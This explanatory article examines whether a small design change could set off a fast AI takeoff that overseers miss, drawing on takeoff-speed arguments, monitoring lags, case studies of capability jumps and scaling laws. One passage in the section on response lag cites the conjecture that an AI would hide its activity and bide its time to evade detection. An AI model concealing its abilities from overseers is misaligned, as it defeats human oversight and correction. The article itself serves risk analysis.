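# Fast, unnoticed AI takeoff from a small design change: how it could happen and whether overseers would see it in time

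## What would a fast, unnoticed takeoff from a small change be?

A fast, unnoticed AI takeoff from a small design change is a hypothetical event in which engineers alter something minor in how they build or train an AI system, and its abilities rise far above what earlier progress suggested. Within minutes or days, the system reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The people responsible for it do not notice until it is over. Some AI forecasters take this possibility seriously, but nobody has observed such an event, so the case for it rests on theory, analogies and smaller jumps in AI performance.

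The oldest part of the idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 essay "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument gives a condition for runaway growth but not its speed, and it doesn't involve small changes, because it starts with a machine that has already surpassed people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a program slightly better than humans at general problem-solving that would set off the explosion by improving itself. By 2008 he was also citing the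 small genetic gap between chimpanzees and humans to argue that a machine might become far more powerful once its last missing part was in place. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by speed and asked what people could do in each.

### How developers build a model, and where a small change gets in

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A network's architecture determines which operations it performs and in what order. During a training run, a program feeds the network text, the network predicts the next piece, and the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A large model's training run takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a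 checkpoint, which engineers can test while the run continues.

The resulting network is good at continuing text but awkward to use. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. They show it worked examples and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. They then add tools around the finished model, such as standing instructions, a web browser, a place to run code, or a program that calls the model repeatedly until a task is done.

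A small change can enter at any of these stages, and the stage affects how soon anyone could see the result. A new operation in the architecture does nothing until developers train a network that contains it. Training a large model takes weeks, during which the effect might show in the prediction error or in tests on checkpoints. A new scoring rule in post-training acts on a network that already exists, so the wait is usually shorter. A change to the surrounding tools needs no training and takes effect as soon as someone switches it on. Because the weights stay the same, the developer's earlier test results still look valid, even though they may no longer describe what the whole system can do.

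"Small" can also mean different things: few lines of code edited, few person-years of research behind the edit, or little extra compute (processing power) used. Changing one number in a settings file so that a training run lasts ten times as long is a one-line edit that takes no research, but it multiplies the compute by ten. Conversely, a few lines that need no extra compute can take a team years to find. Compute probably matters most to outside observers, because a tenfold increase in spending on chips and electricity leaves traces beyond the laboratory, while an edited file does not.

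### Jumps, and growth that is merely fast

A system's capability is what it can do under competent elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out an ability. Weak elicitation makes a system look less capable than it is.

A jump is a gain well above the earlier trend, and its size is clearest in years of earlier progress. If test scores had been rising by 10 points a year and the next year's system gained 40, that is four years of progress in one. Researchers often measure efficiency gains in effective compute. A method that needs half the compute for the same result counts as a doubling of compute.

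Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. For Bostrom, it begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has access to the information sources and technology of a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Both points are hard to identify in practice, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and forecasting of AI, observes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. A takeoff is also different from a jump in ability, which can happen far below human level with no further effect and need not occur during a takeoff.

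The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano based his view of takeoff on that last possibility. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of extremely powerful AI first, and those will already transform the world. On this view, progress is continuous, meaning that each system's capability stays close to the trend set by earlier systems, even if that trend becomes very steep. Progress is discontinuous when capability, or its rate of growth, departs from the earlier trend between one system and the next.

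Christiano also proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times a present-day rate of 3 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. His example is a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, which doesn't require a sudden jump. Davidson expects it to take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Christiano does not rule out a more abrupt takeoff, and Astral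 Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability for a fast takeoff at about one in three.

*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes a takeoff's speed from its continuity, which it treats as a measure of surprise. A takeoff can be fast and predictable, or slow with unexpected leaps.

How continuous progress looks depends on what is measured. The forum post *takes on takeoff* points out that a smooth change in compute or in training error can produce a sudden jump in a later measure, such as accuracy on a task. In an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky raised the related objection that an almost critical nuclear pile did exist before the first self-sustaining reaction, but only an hour before. Christiano's intermediate versions may well exist, then, and still be of little use as a warning,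 because they help an overseer only if they last long enough for someone to examine them and draw the right conclusion.

### How fast is fast?

Bostrom distinguishes three speeds by how long the takeoff lasts, and the length largely settles who hears of it and what they can do.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties | News has plenty of time to spread |
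| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing systems, with little time to analyse or build new ones | Possibly only a small group of insiders |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | At most simple actions, nearly all planned beforehand | Little time for word to get out |

Bostrom writes of a fast takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." He claims only that a takeoff this fast could pass unnoticed, and leaves open how likely that is. He also grants that a transformation of this size and speed has no precedent outside myth and religion. He still thinks that a takeoff, if one comes, will probably be explosive, because a great deal of design effort may be applied to a system that has become easy to improve.

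The labels are confusing because other writers use them for different lengths of time. CeSIA calls a takeoff over months or years slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate, and Christiano's slow takeoff may also take only a few years. Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts minutes to days, is the kind that matters for going unnoticed. An argument that AI could advance rapidly within a year does not show that a takeoff would be that fast.

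### Three claims and a timing condition

The hypothesis joins three claims:

1. A small change can cause a large jump in capability.
2. The growth that follows can be fast.
3. Overseers can miss it.

Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. A small change might produce a large jump in ability and then stall, leaving a stable system that people can study for as long as they like. Growth might be very fast at the end of a long, expensive and highly visible build-up that involved no small change. Overseers might fail for a year to discover an ability in a system that would never improve itself. So an example of a few lines of code that greatly improved a model is evidence for the claim about small changes, but not evidence that a takeoff would be fast or go unnoticed.

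What connects the claims is timing. Detection lag is the time between a capability appearing and the responsible people knowing of it. Response lag is the time between their knowing and their acting effectively. A jump outpaces monitoring when

detection lag + response lag > time the system needs to reach a dangerous level,

with the clock on both sides starting when the new capability appears. "Knowing" asks for more than having the data. An engineer who sees an unusually good number and files it as a pleasant surprise, or as a bug in the test, has not yet detected anything in this sense.

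Overseers can notice a takeoff and still fail to stop it. Suppose a developer tests its newest system once a week and needs three days to interpret a worrying result, agree on what to do and shut the system down. In the worst case, the two delays add up to ten days. That leaves about twenty days to spare if the system takes a month to become dangerous. If the system takes only two days, the developer would be too late even with instant detection, because the response alone takes three days.

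Preparation can bring the response lag close to zero. Bostrom compares the simple actions possible in the slowest of the fast takeoffs to opening the "nuclear suitcase", a step planned long in advance. He also allows that an outsider who believes a project is close to success might intervene before the takeoff starts, which would make the detection lag in the inequality negative. The system's own behaviour could lengthen the detection lag. Yudkowsky expects, though this is conjecture, that an AI able to hide most but not all of its activity would bide its time, so the lag would grow as the system became more dangerous.

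### Who would have to notice?

The detection lag depends on the observer, because different people see different things at different times. The developer has the training records, the checkpoints and staff who use the system daily, so it can in principle know within hours. An outside evaluator can test a model only once the developer grants access, and may see nothing of what the system did inside the company before then. A government depends on what developers and evaluators tell it, unless it has its own testers or surveillance. Most of the public first learns of a takeoff from a product launch or a news story.

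Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, consider frontier laboratories best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, which they regard as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They expect outsiders who infer it from indirect signals to do far worse. They also think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and they ask for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. These conclusions are the researchers' judgement, and they did not test any monitoring system. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. Even so, it is hard to dispute that laboratories have better access to the relevant evidence than outsiders do.

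Overseers also differ in how quickly they can respond. A developer can halt its own training run without outside approval. A government may be able to halt everyone's, but it hears later and usually has to consult, draft and enforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that the challenges of an intelligence explosion would come much faster than human institutions are designed to handle. In a three-day takeoff, an engineer might understand what was happening on the second day and still have time to stop the run, while a regulator who first heard of it on the fourth could do nothing. If the same growth took eighteen months, the regulator might have time to act.

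## How large are the jumps that small changes have produced so far?

Small changes have raised AI systems' scores on particular tests several times over. Researchers and companies measured this in at least five cases between 2022 and 2026. The changes ranged from one added sentence to a new way of training. Most measurements compare the same system with and without the change, so they show its effect but rarely how many years of ordinary progress that effect equals. A gain of 60 points on a school arithmetic test may also mean less than a gain of 5 points on a hard one.

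### Asking a model to write out its working

In early 2022, a language model given an arithmetic word problem typically answered immediately, and the answer was usually wrong. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) added the five-word sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question. The model then wrote out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and gave its final answer in response to a second prompt. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, this raised accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K, another set of word problems. The gains required no retraining, only the change in prompting and the computing time to generate the extra text.

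The sentence also worked on Google's PaLM, raising its MultiArith score from 25.5 to 66.1 per cent. It helped with some puzzles outside arithmetic, such as tracking shuffled objects, but on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the score fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. It did not help small models. The wording also mattered a lot. On MultiArith, "Let's think" reached only 57.5 per cent, and "Abrakadabra!" only 15.5.

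Some of the apparent gain came from a poor comparison. On StrategyQA, whose questions require a chain of unstated inferences, the step-by-step prompt seemed to raise the score from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent. But when Kojima and colleagues changed the closing phrase of the plain prompt to "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 per cent without writing out any reasoning. The same change raised the plain prompt's score on MultiArith only from 17.7 to 22.7 per cent, so the arithmetic gain still holds.

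Adding the sentence didn't change the model's weights, so the ability was already there. Earlier models probably had it too, because the largest version of OpenAI's original GPT-3, released in 2020, also improved sharply with the added sentence. A weaker version of the trick, the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", scores 72.2 per cent on MultiArith. Two other researchers, Reynolds and McDonell, had demonstrated it on a simple problem in 2021, but didn't measure it across tests. By the time of the 2022 paper, another team had done better by putting worked examples in the prompt. With eight examples, that method reaches 93 per cent on MultiArith.

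Although there was no sudden discovery, more than a year passed between GPT-3's release and the first published measurements of what step-by-step prompting could get such models to do. Anyone with access could have typed the prompt during that time. The undetected skill was school arithmetic, and the delay in detection did no harm.

### Rewarding the reasoning that works

A prompt makes use of whatever reasoning the model picked up from its training text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried rewarding the model whenever its reasoning led to a right answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights that had finished its main training on text, known as pretraining. They skipped the usual stage of showing it worked examples. For each question in mathematics, coding, science or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program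 checked whether each final answer was correct and whether the attempt followed the required layout. It then compared each attempt with the other 15:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training strengthened whatever led to attempts with a positive advantage and weakened whatever led to the rest. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 training steps, the model, R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

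R1-Zero's training run was cheap compared with pretraining. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.66 million hours of chip time, or about $5.3 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and covered 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million attempts during its training. If every attempt had run to the maximum length, the total would have been roughly 211 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the pretraining text, and typical attempts were much shorter. Token counts are only a rough guide to cost, because the model has to write each token before training can process it, but they suggest that the run cost a few per cent as much as pretraining.

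The scoring rule fits in a few lines, but the change took substantial research effort. The paper lists 18 core contributors, and the team had to build software that could generate, check and learn from millions of long answers.

R1-Zero's gain was also broader than the others. The model did well in coding competitions and on graduate-level science questions as well as in mathematics, but poorly on tasks where no program could check the answer. It wrote badly and mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. On a test of following instructions it scored 46.6 per cent, against 83.3 per cent for R1, the finished model that DeepSeek produced with several further rounds of training.

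A smaller jump came during the run, at step 8,200, when the team changed one number, doubling the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both rose abruptly. The engineers were already plotting AIME accuracy throughout training, so the effect appeared on their chart.

The ability may already have been latent in the base model. Guo and colleagues believe that pretrained networks hold substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that good questions, a reliable checker and enough compute unlock it. They mention that the pretraining text was rich in mathematics and code, and that some of its web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The formula also suggests that some of the ability was there before training. It gives no attempt an advantage if all 16 attempts at a problem earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that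 problem about which approach is better. The base model therefore had to get some problems right before training could improve it. How much of the ability was there at the start remains unclear, since thousands of rounds of training could have assembled strategies that the base model never produced whole.

### Did reasoning models arrive suddenly?

Four months before DeepSeek's paper on R1-Zero, in September 2024, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model and an earlier model of the same type. To people outside OpenAI, a new kind of model had appeared in a day.

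One argument in online debates about takeoff is that reasoning models arrived gradually, because OpenAI already had a prototype in November 2023 and spent a long time developing it. The date comes from a forum comment rather than an OpenAI publication, and the comment doesn't describe how good the prototype was. An early prototype is plausible, since companies rarely launch a product as soon as it works, but it is weak evidence that ability rose smoothly.

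If the date is right, it supports Christiano's expectation that weaker versions come first. It also means that OpenAI's staff knew roughly ten months before the public did, so during that time the weaker version was a warning only to people inside the company.

### One model, two scores: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Prompts and rewards get a model to reason, but the most striking recent result, on a test called ARC-AGI-3, came from letting a model keep the reasoning it had already done. The test, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. A program called a harness connects the model to the game. It shows the model each screen, passes back its move and controls how much of the earlier play the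 model can see.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model's best score was 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness called the Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. Between moves, the model keeps the notes it chose to write down but loses the hidden reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its models. With these, the hidden reasoning carries over between moves, and when the record grows too long, a process called compaction condenses it so that the model can still use earlier work.

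ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
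| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. When effort levels match, the gap is smallest at maximum effort and largest at low effort. The higher-scoring adapter runs also cost less at every level, between about $17,000 and $23,000, compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 for runs in the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none still beat Astra in the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points.

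ARC Prize published both scores on the same day for the same model, so the difference between them is not a gain over time. The Standard score shows how Astra compares with other companies' models under equal conditions, and the adapter score shows what it can do with its maker's own software around it. Some people confused the two by comparing Astra's adapter score of 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did this. Buntz (2026) reported both figures and explained the difference on launch day in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

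In a fair comparison, with both models in the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise. ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step-function change, and the foundation's Greg Kamradt used similar words in OpenAI's launch post. But ARC Prize doesn't trace the rise to any one change in how OpenAI built the model. The result is evidence that ability can jump between one model and the next on a particular test, but we can learn little from it about whether a small change can cause such a jump.

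Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a smaller effect from the same harness fix, applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's researchers were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple puzzle games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game again on every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same games.

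OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same effect, and it was larger. More important for the hypothesis, ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already used both settings. The earlier test, run without them, understated what the product could do, and an overseer who relied on it alone would have underestimated the model.

Astra's adapter result is also the closest any of these cases comes to superhuman ability. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human player who finished the level, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize does not claim that this amounts to general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them much more clearly defined than most of what people do.

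### New abilities in very small networks

A better prompt or harness can only bring out abilities a network already has. Two other results came from changing the network's design and training it from scratch, so hidden abilities can't explain them.

One example concerns addition. Today's language models are transformers, which need a label on each piece of text to mark its position. The usual labels count from the beginning of the whole text, so in a long sum the hundreds digits of the two numbers get unrelated labels, and the network has to learn which digits belong together. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, restarted the count at each number and wrote the digits in reverse, units first, so that digits in the same column shared a label. During training, the count began at a random value from 1 to 100, so the training data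 included high labels even though the numbers were short.

"Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings" describes small transformers trained for one day on a single graphics chip, using numbers of up to 20 digits. They reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on sums with 100-digit numbers. The best earlier method worked on numbers up to 2.5 times as long as those in its training, while the new one worked on numbers up to six times as long, or 120 digits. Adding labels that mark each digit's position within its number was enough to give 92.9 per cent accuracy on sums longer than any in training. Feeding the original sum into every layer and running the same layer repeatedly raised that to 99.1 per cent.

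This jump also followed a weaker method, in which earlier researchers inserted a letter beside each digit to mark its column. That doubled the length of the answer and worked unreliably. Some of their networks were nearly perfect at 100 digits, while others of the same design scored zero at 90 because training had started from different random values. McLeish and colleagues' method also helped somewhat with sorting short lists and multiplying numbers of up to 15 digits. Pocket calculators already do this arithmetic better, and the gain did not spread to other tasks.

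The other result concerns the older ARC tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver sees two or three examples of a coloured grid being transformed and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3. The model keeps a draft answer and a scratch record. It updates the record six times, revises the draft, and repeats this cycle many times. Training for the ARC tests took about three days on four chips, or fewer than 300 chip-hours, compared with 2.66 million for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining on a different type of chip.

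The model scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had scored 40.3 and 5.0 with about four times as many weights, so the gain in score was modest. People were surprised that such a small network could do this well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vastly larger general-purpose model, scored 37.0 and 4.9, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7 and 16.0. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, lists the work as the winner of its paper award.

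A change of a few lines of code produced a bigger jump on Sudoku. When a network makes a mistake, training works backwards through its calculations to find which weights to adjust. The predecessor's training went back through only the last two of six steps to save memory, whereas Jolicoeur-Martineau went back through a full cycle. With the rest of the new design held fixed, this change raised accuracy on very hard Sudokus from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent.

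The model's ability was limited to these puzzles, and no version of it can hold a conversation or write a program. Each type of puzzle needed its own training run, and the version that did best at Sudoku scored zero on mazes. For the ARC tests, the model used a separate learned code for each puzzle and gave the most common answer across 1,000 altered copies of it.

The predecessor's creators credited its performance to a design modelled on the brain, in which two networks work at different speeds. A later analysis by ARC Prize found that this design added only about 3 points, raising the score from 35.7 to 39.0 per cent, while revising the answer over several rounds had doubled it from 19 to 39. Jolicoeur-Martineau still has no theory of why repeated revision works better than a larger network. Developers can therefore measure a jump correctly and still be wrong about its cause, which makes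 it hard to predict what the same change would do in a bigger system.

The paper also reports changes that failed, which is unusual. Adding layers made the model worse, as did a popular technique that splits a network into specialised parts. Researchers seldom write papers about failures like these, so published successes make small changes look more powerful than they are on average.

### How close do these cases come to the hypothesis?

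The broad gains all came from large networks on which a company had already spent millions of dollars, and the changes mostly brought out or built on abilities those networks already had. The clearly new abilities came from networks that took a few days of chip time to train, and each was limited to one kind of problem. A fast takeoff from a small change would need an inexpensive edit that gives a general system new abilities in most fields at once. R1-Zero comes nearest, but it improved mainly on questions whose answers a program can check.

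After each gain, the score stayed the same until people made another change. The cases therefore support the claim that small changes can cause large jumps, at least on particular tests, but not the claim that fast growth follows.

The evidence is mixed on whether overseers would notice such a jump. The people who made these changes were looking for an improvement and had a test ready, so they saw the result almost at once. Jumps are easiest to detect in that situation, and in none of the five cases did an engineer change something for an unrelated reason and get a more capable system. People did miss GPT-3's ability at arithmetic and a model's ability at the puzzle games, because they had tested the models under conditions that held them back. The models' weights did not change in the meantime, so the delay did little harm.

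Five published successes show that a single edit has raised a test score by 60 points, and that no edit so far has produced a general leap to superhuman ability. They can't show how large the next jump might be.

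## How can a small change have a large effect?

A small change can have a large effect in at least four ways. Its benefit may grow with the amount of compute a developer uses. It may remove errors that accumulate over a long task, or supply a missing part whose absence had limited other abilities. It may also cause an abrupt gain during training. Researchers have measured growing benefits and abrupt gains in real networks, though mostly in small ones. The argument about errors rests on arithmetic and a strong assumption.

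### Benefits that grow with compute

Developers track a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by about the same percentage. Researchers call the curve of loss against compute a scaling law, and the exponent in its formula sets how steeply the curve falls. Many improvements lower the whole curve without changing its slope, so they save the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. A scale-dependent improvement saves a larger fraction in larger runs, usually because it makes the curve steeper.

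Suppose, as an idealised example, that error falls as C^-0.05 under an old method and as C^-0.06 under a new one, where C is the compute used. Suppose also that the two methods do equally well at some amount of compute, C0. Ten times more compute then cuts the old method's error by 11 per cent and the new method's by 13. If the new method uses compute C, the old one needs a different amount, C_old, to reach the same error:

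(C_old / C0)^-0.05 = (C / C0)^-0.06

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the new method's advantage:

C_old / C = (C / C0)^0.2

At a thousand times C0, the old method needs about 4 times as much compute as the new one. At a hundred million times C0, it needs about 40 times as much. Even there, the new method's error is only 17 per cent lower, but the old method needs a lot more compute to match it because extra compute reduces error so slowly. Below C0, the old method is more efficient. At a thousandth of C0, the new method needs about 4 times as much compute as the old one, and a researcher who tested it only at that size would probably drop it.

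These advantages can also be measured in years of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model training became about 2.83 times more efficient each year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a fourfold advantage equals about 16 months of progress, and a fortyfold advantage equals about three and a half years.

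To find out where those gains had come from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found that the rest fell with compute with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the compute budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, the fitted curves give a gap of about 77 times.

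Extending the curves to 2023 budgets gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. That figure is very uncertain, because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million weights. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, keeping the curves fixed at a measured point, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. They also say that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

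A correction to how developers divided their compute between a larger network and more training text is a better example of a small change than the transformer, which was a new architecture. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into making the network larger. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that network and text should grow in equal proportion. The correction took serious research to find, but applying it means changing two numbers. The two recipes give similar results at small budgets, but the difference grows as budgets increase. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the new recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the old one at 2023 budgets, which is roughly 15 months of progress at Ho's rate. They derived this from published formulas and did not train models to check it.

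Most of the changes tested had smaller effects that stayed constant with scale. Four refinements to the transformer after 2017 raised its exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes between the LSTM and a modern transformer predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold saving. A developer therefore can't count on a dozen small gains combining into one very large one.

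### Can a small edit steepen the curve?

Researchers disagree about whether an edit to today's transformers can change the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from general features of these models, such as softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. By their account, the reducible part of the loss falls with compute C as C^(-1/6) when a developer balances model size and data well, and design changes affect only the constant in front. A given improvement would then save the same fraction of compute at any size. Formulas with these fixed exponents fit published results from several model families. Liu and Gore present this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, and they leave open that a different kind of model could have better exponents.

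Results on optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts the weights, mostly agree with them. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) raised the exponent from 0.12 to 0.31 in a simplified mathematical model of learning with a more sophisticated optimiser, but they do not know whether large language models would behave the same way. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports almost identical exponents at large scale, 0.029 to 0.030, for all the optimisers it compares. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) concludes only that fitting a separate exponent for each optimiser gives unreliable results and that a shared one works better. That could mean the exponents are equal, or that the data are too noisy to separate them.

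Other edits seem to change the slope slightly. In its survey of earlier work, *Logarithmic-time Schedules* lists exponents of 0.051 and 0.056 for two ways of setting a network's starting weights. If the two curves crossed at compute C0, the method with the larger exponent would have a compute advantage of about 2 times at a thousand times C0 and about 6 times at a hundred million times C0.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. In one small change, the network rescales the signal passing between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an early block. At 10^20 operations, a standard transformer needed 1.25 times as much compute to match this network, and the ratio rose with scale. Adding layers partway through training worked better, with a ratio of 1.55.

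Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately, so poor tuning of a competing design is unlikely to explain the result. They then trained a network that grew in this way, with 7.4 billion weights, using eight times the compute of the largest run behind their curves. Its loss matched the curve's prediction. Its advantage at that size was 1.8, and they project an advantage of 2.7 at 10^25 operations, more than 8,000 times the compute of that run. If the projection holds, this change to the architecture would be worth about one year of progress at Ho's rate, which is useful but far from enough for a takeoff.

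### What small trials miss

An improvement whose benefit grows with scale can look worthless in a small trial. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried several changes on two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Together, three changes that they expected to help at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Changes that they expected to help only at large scale made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one.

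Josephson (2025), a member of that team, wrote *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* for the research organisation Epoch AI. He contrasts the 3.5-fold gain with the team's estimate of a 10- to 50-fold gain or more from changes that depend on scale, chiefly the transformer. He attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative historical gain to such changes. His evidence for the large figures comes from published results, because the team's own networks were too small to show them. The team's method of sorting changes was also rough, since it relied partly on whether a change appeared only in the largest models.

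Estimates of the gain from a single change can also differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

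Small trials can also understate the benefit of a design change. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes experiments that combined model designs and training texts from different years between 2019 and 2025. In training runs of 10^19 operations, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. The experimenters warn that they may have missed design gains that appear only at larger scale. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large networks, which have room to learn from poor text.

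If some design changes help much more at large scale than in small tests, that both supports and weakens the hypothesis of an unnoticed takeoff. A developer might adopt a change that looked minor in tests and get a much better model than expected from a full-size run. But if only large trials reveal the best changes, finding them takes a lot of compute and time, which would also slow down an AI that was trying to improve itself. The forecaster Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and points out that algorithmic progress did not slow as the number of frontier-scale runs fell. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips, which is enough to show some effects of scale.

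Davidson's point is stronger when researchers test at several sizes. In the worked example, the two methods look the same in a single trial at C0, but trials at three or four sizes reveal the steeper slope. Chen and colleagues predicted the loss of their larger network this way. A surprise is most likely when a team tests a change only once, at one size.

A design change can have a larger effect if it is discovered later. Forethought observes that a change worth a factor of 3 today might be worth 100 once training runs use far more compute. Larger runs would also make the change easier to find, because even a crude version would beat a well-tuned alternative. On this argument, an idea overlooked for ten years could, in its first large run, deliver the benefit that had built up over that time. But that run would still take weeks, and engineers watching it would see the loss drop below the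 expected curve.

### Errors that compound over a long task

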